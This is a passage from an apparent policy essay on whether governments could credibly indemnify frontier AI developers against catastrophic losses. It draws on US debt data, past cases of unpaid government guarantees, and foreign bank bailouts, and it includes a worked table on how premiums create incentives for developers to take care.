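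The government would start from a weak fiscal position. In September 2026 the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget put the gross national debt at $40 trillion and noted that interest already cost more than defense (*CBO Estimates $2.0 Trillion Deficit for First 11 Months of FY 2026*, 2026). Higher interest rates could do more damage than the indemnity claim itself. EconoTimes reported that deficits through 2036 would be $6 trillion larger if rates stayed 1.5 percentage points above the official forecast (*Congressional Budget Office Puts Higher-Rate Deficit Cost at $6 Trillion*, 2026).

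One $500 billion claim probably wouldn't raise interest rates much. It would increase government debt by about 1.6 percent of GDP. By the Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb, that would raise rates by about 0.03 percentage points, which would add a little over $100 billion to deficits by 2036. Investors bought Treasury bonds during most of the 2008 and 2020 crises, which lowered the government's borrowing costs. They might not buy them if an attack had disabled the payments system or made them doubt the government's control of the country.

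The United States borrows in dollars and can create more of them, so it never has to default on a dollar claim. But new dollars can't replace power stations or the people who ran them. If a catastrophe destroyed $10 trillion of wealth, about a third of the country's annual output, the government could pay full compensation only by taking a great deal from other people, many of them also victims, or by letting inflation reduce what each payment could buy. Trout concedes that the government could pay nothing after human extinction, but its ability to pay would start to fail in catastrophes well short of that.

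### A legislature can change its mind

Congress has refused to pay insurers what it promised them. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 committed the government to share the losses of health insurers that set their prices too low between 2014 and 2016. Congress later barred the health department from using its main funds for the payments. Several small insurers had closed by the time the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the government still owed the money, about $12 billion, because the law said that it "shall pay".

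A fixed budget can also fall short. In February 2019, the federal fund for people made ill by the September 11 attacks announced that it was running out of money and would cut pending awards by half and later ones by 70 percent. That July, Congress gave the fund enough money to restore the awards. The victims were well known and had public sympathy, and they needed far less than $500 billion.

Congress also limits total federal borrowing. In July 2025 it set the limit at $41.1 trillion, about $1.1 trillion above the debt reported in September 2026. If an AI claim arrived when the government was near the limit, the Treasury could owe money it could not legally borrow.

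An indemnity law could reduce these risks by stating that the government shall pay, appropriating the money permanently, and exempting the borrowing from the debt limit. Collier and colleagues want similar powers for their reinsurer, because an insurer of rare disasters will in some years pay out more than it collects. A later Congress could repeal any of these provisions, but it would have to do so openly, and developers holding signed contracts could sue.

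### Victims abroad and small host countries

Less than a third of the losses in the Lloyd's payments scenario fall on the United States. If the damage in the running example were divided the same way, Americans would suffer $157 billion of it and people in other countries $343 billion. Congress might hesitate to borrow $343 billion to compensate people who can't vote in American elections.

Existing programs already favor victims at home. The Energy Department's nuclear indemnity covers up to $16.6 billion for an accident in the United States but only $2 billion for one abroad. Other countries' programs might not fill the gap. A joint report by an international forum of terrorism insurance pools and the Geneva Association (2026) found that national programs vary widely in how they treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Two victims of the same engineered disease could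 receive very different compensation because they lived in different countries.

Voters in a small country may refuse to cover foreigners' losses, as Iceland's did after one of its banks failed in 2008. Britain and the Netherlands repaid their own residents' deposits and asked Iceland to reimburse them about €4 billion. Iceland's parliament approved two repayment agreements, but voters rejected both in referendums. In 2013 a European court ruled that Iceland had not broken its obligations. The foreign depositors got their money because their own governments could afford to pay first.

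In 2008 Ireland guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' debts, more than twice its yearly output and more than it could afford. It tried to honor the guarantee, but the banks needed about €64 billion of public money, and in 2010 Ireland had to accept emergency loans from the European Union and the IMF. If a country of that size indemnified a frontier developer, it could face a $500 billion claim with no comparable way to borrow.

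American states have the same problem. Florida's public hurricane reinsurer can pay at most $17 billion for a year's storms. It held $7 billion of that in 2024 and would have to borrow much of the rest by issuing bonds that the state doesn't fully guarantee. Collier and colleagues find it understandable that the fund leaves the worst hurricanes to private reinsurers. A similar fund in California, home to several frontier developers, would have to leave out the catastrophes that an indemnity is meant to cover.

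### Paying victims and charging developers

A premium, like a charge for extinction risk, can encourage care even if nobody believes the treasury will pay, as long as the developer can't train or release a model without paying the premium. A government can also compensate victims in full and charge developers nothing.

Whether the government can afford the losses and whether its promise would be believed become linked if it charges only for the losses it intends to cover. In the example, the developer spends an extra $1 billion a year on care, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. The table shows how much of that spending the developer would recover through a lower premium.

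| Losses included in the premium | Yearly premium without the care | Premium reduction from the care |
|---|---|---|
| All $500 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| American victims' $157 billion | $1.57 billion | $630 million |
| The first $100 billion | $1 billion | $400 million |

Only the first premium makes the care worthwhile. Under the other two, the developer would still be liable for the uncovered losses, so care would also reduce its owners' risk of losing their $50 billion. But that reduction is worth only another $200 million a year to them, which leaves the total benefit of care below $1 billion. A government that limits its exposure should therefore still charge for the whole expected harm, including harm to people it doesn't plan to compensate.

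Developers would object to paying for cover they didn't get, and they could move to a country that charged less. A small country that depended on one developer could do little to stop it from leaving. But a country with many of the developer's customers could make paying the premium a condition of selling there, wherever the developer trained its models.
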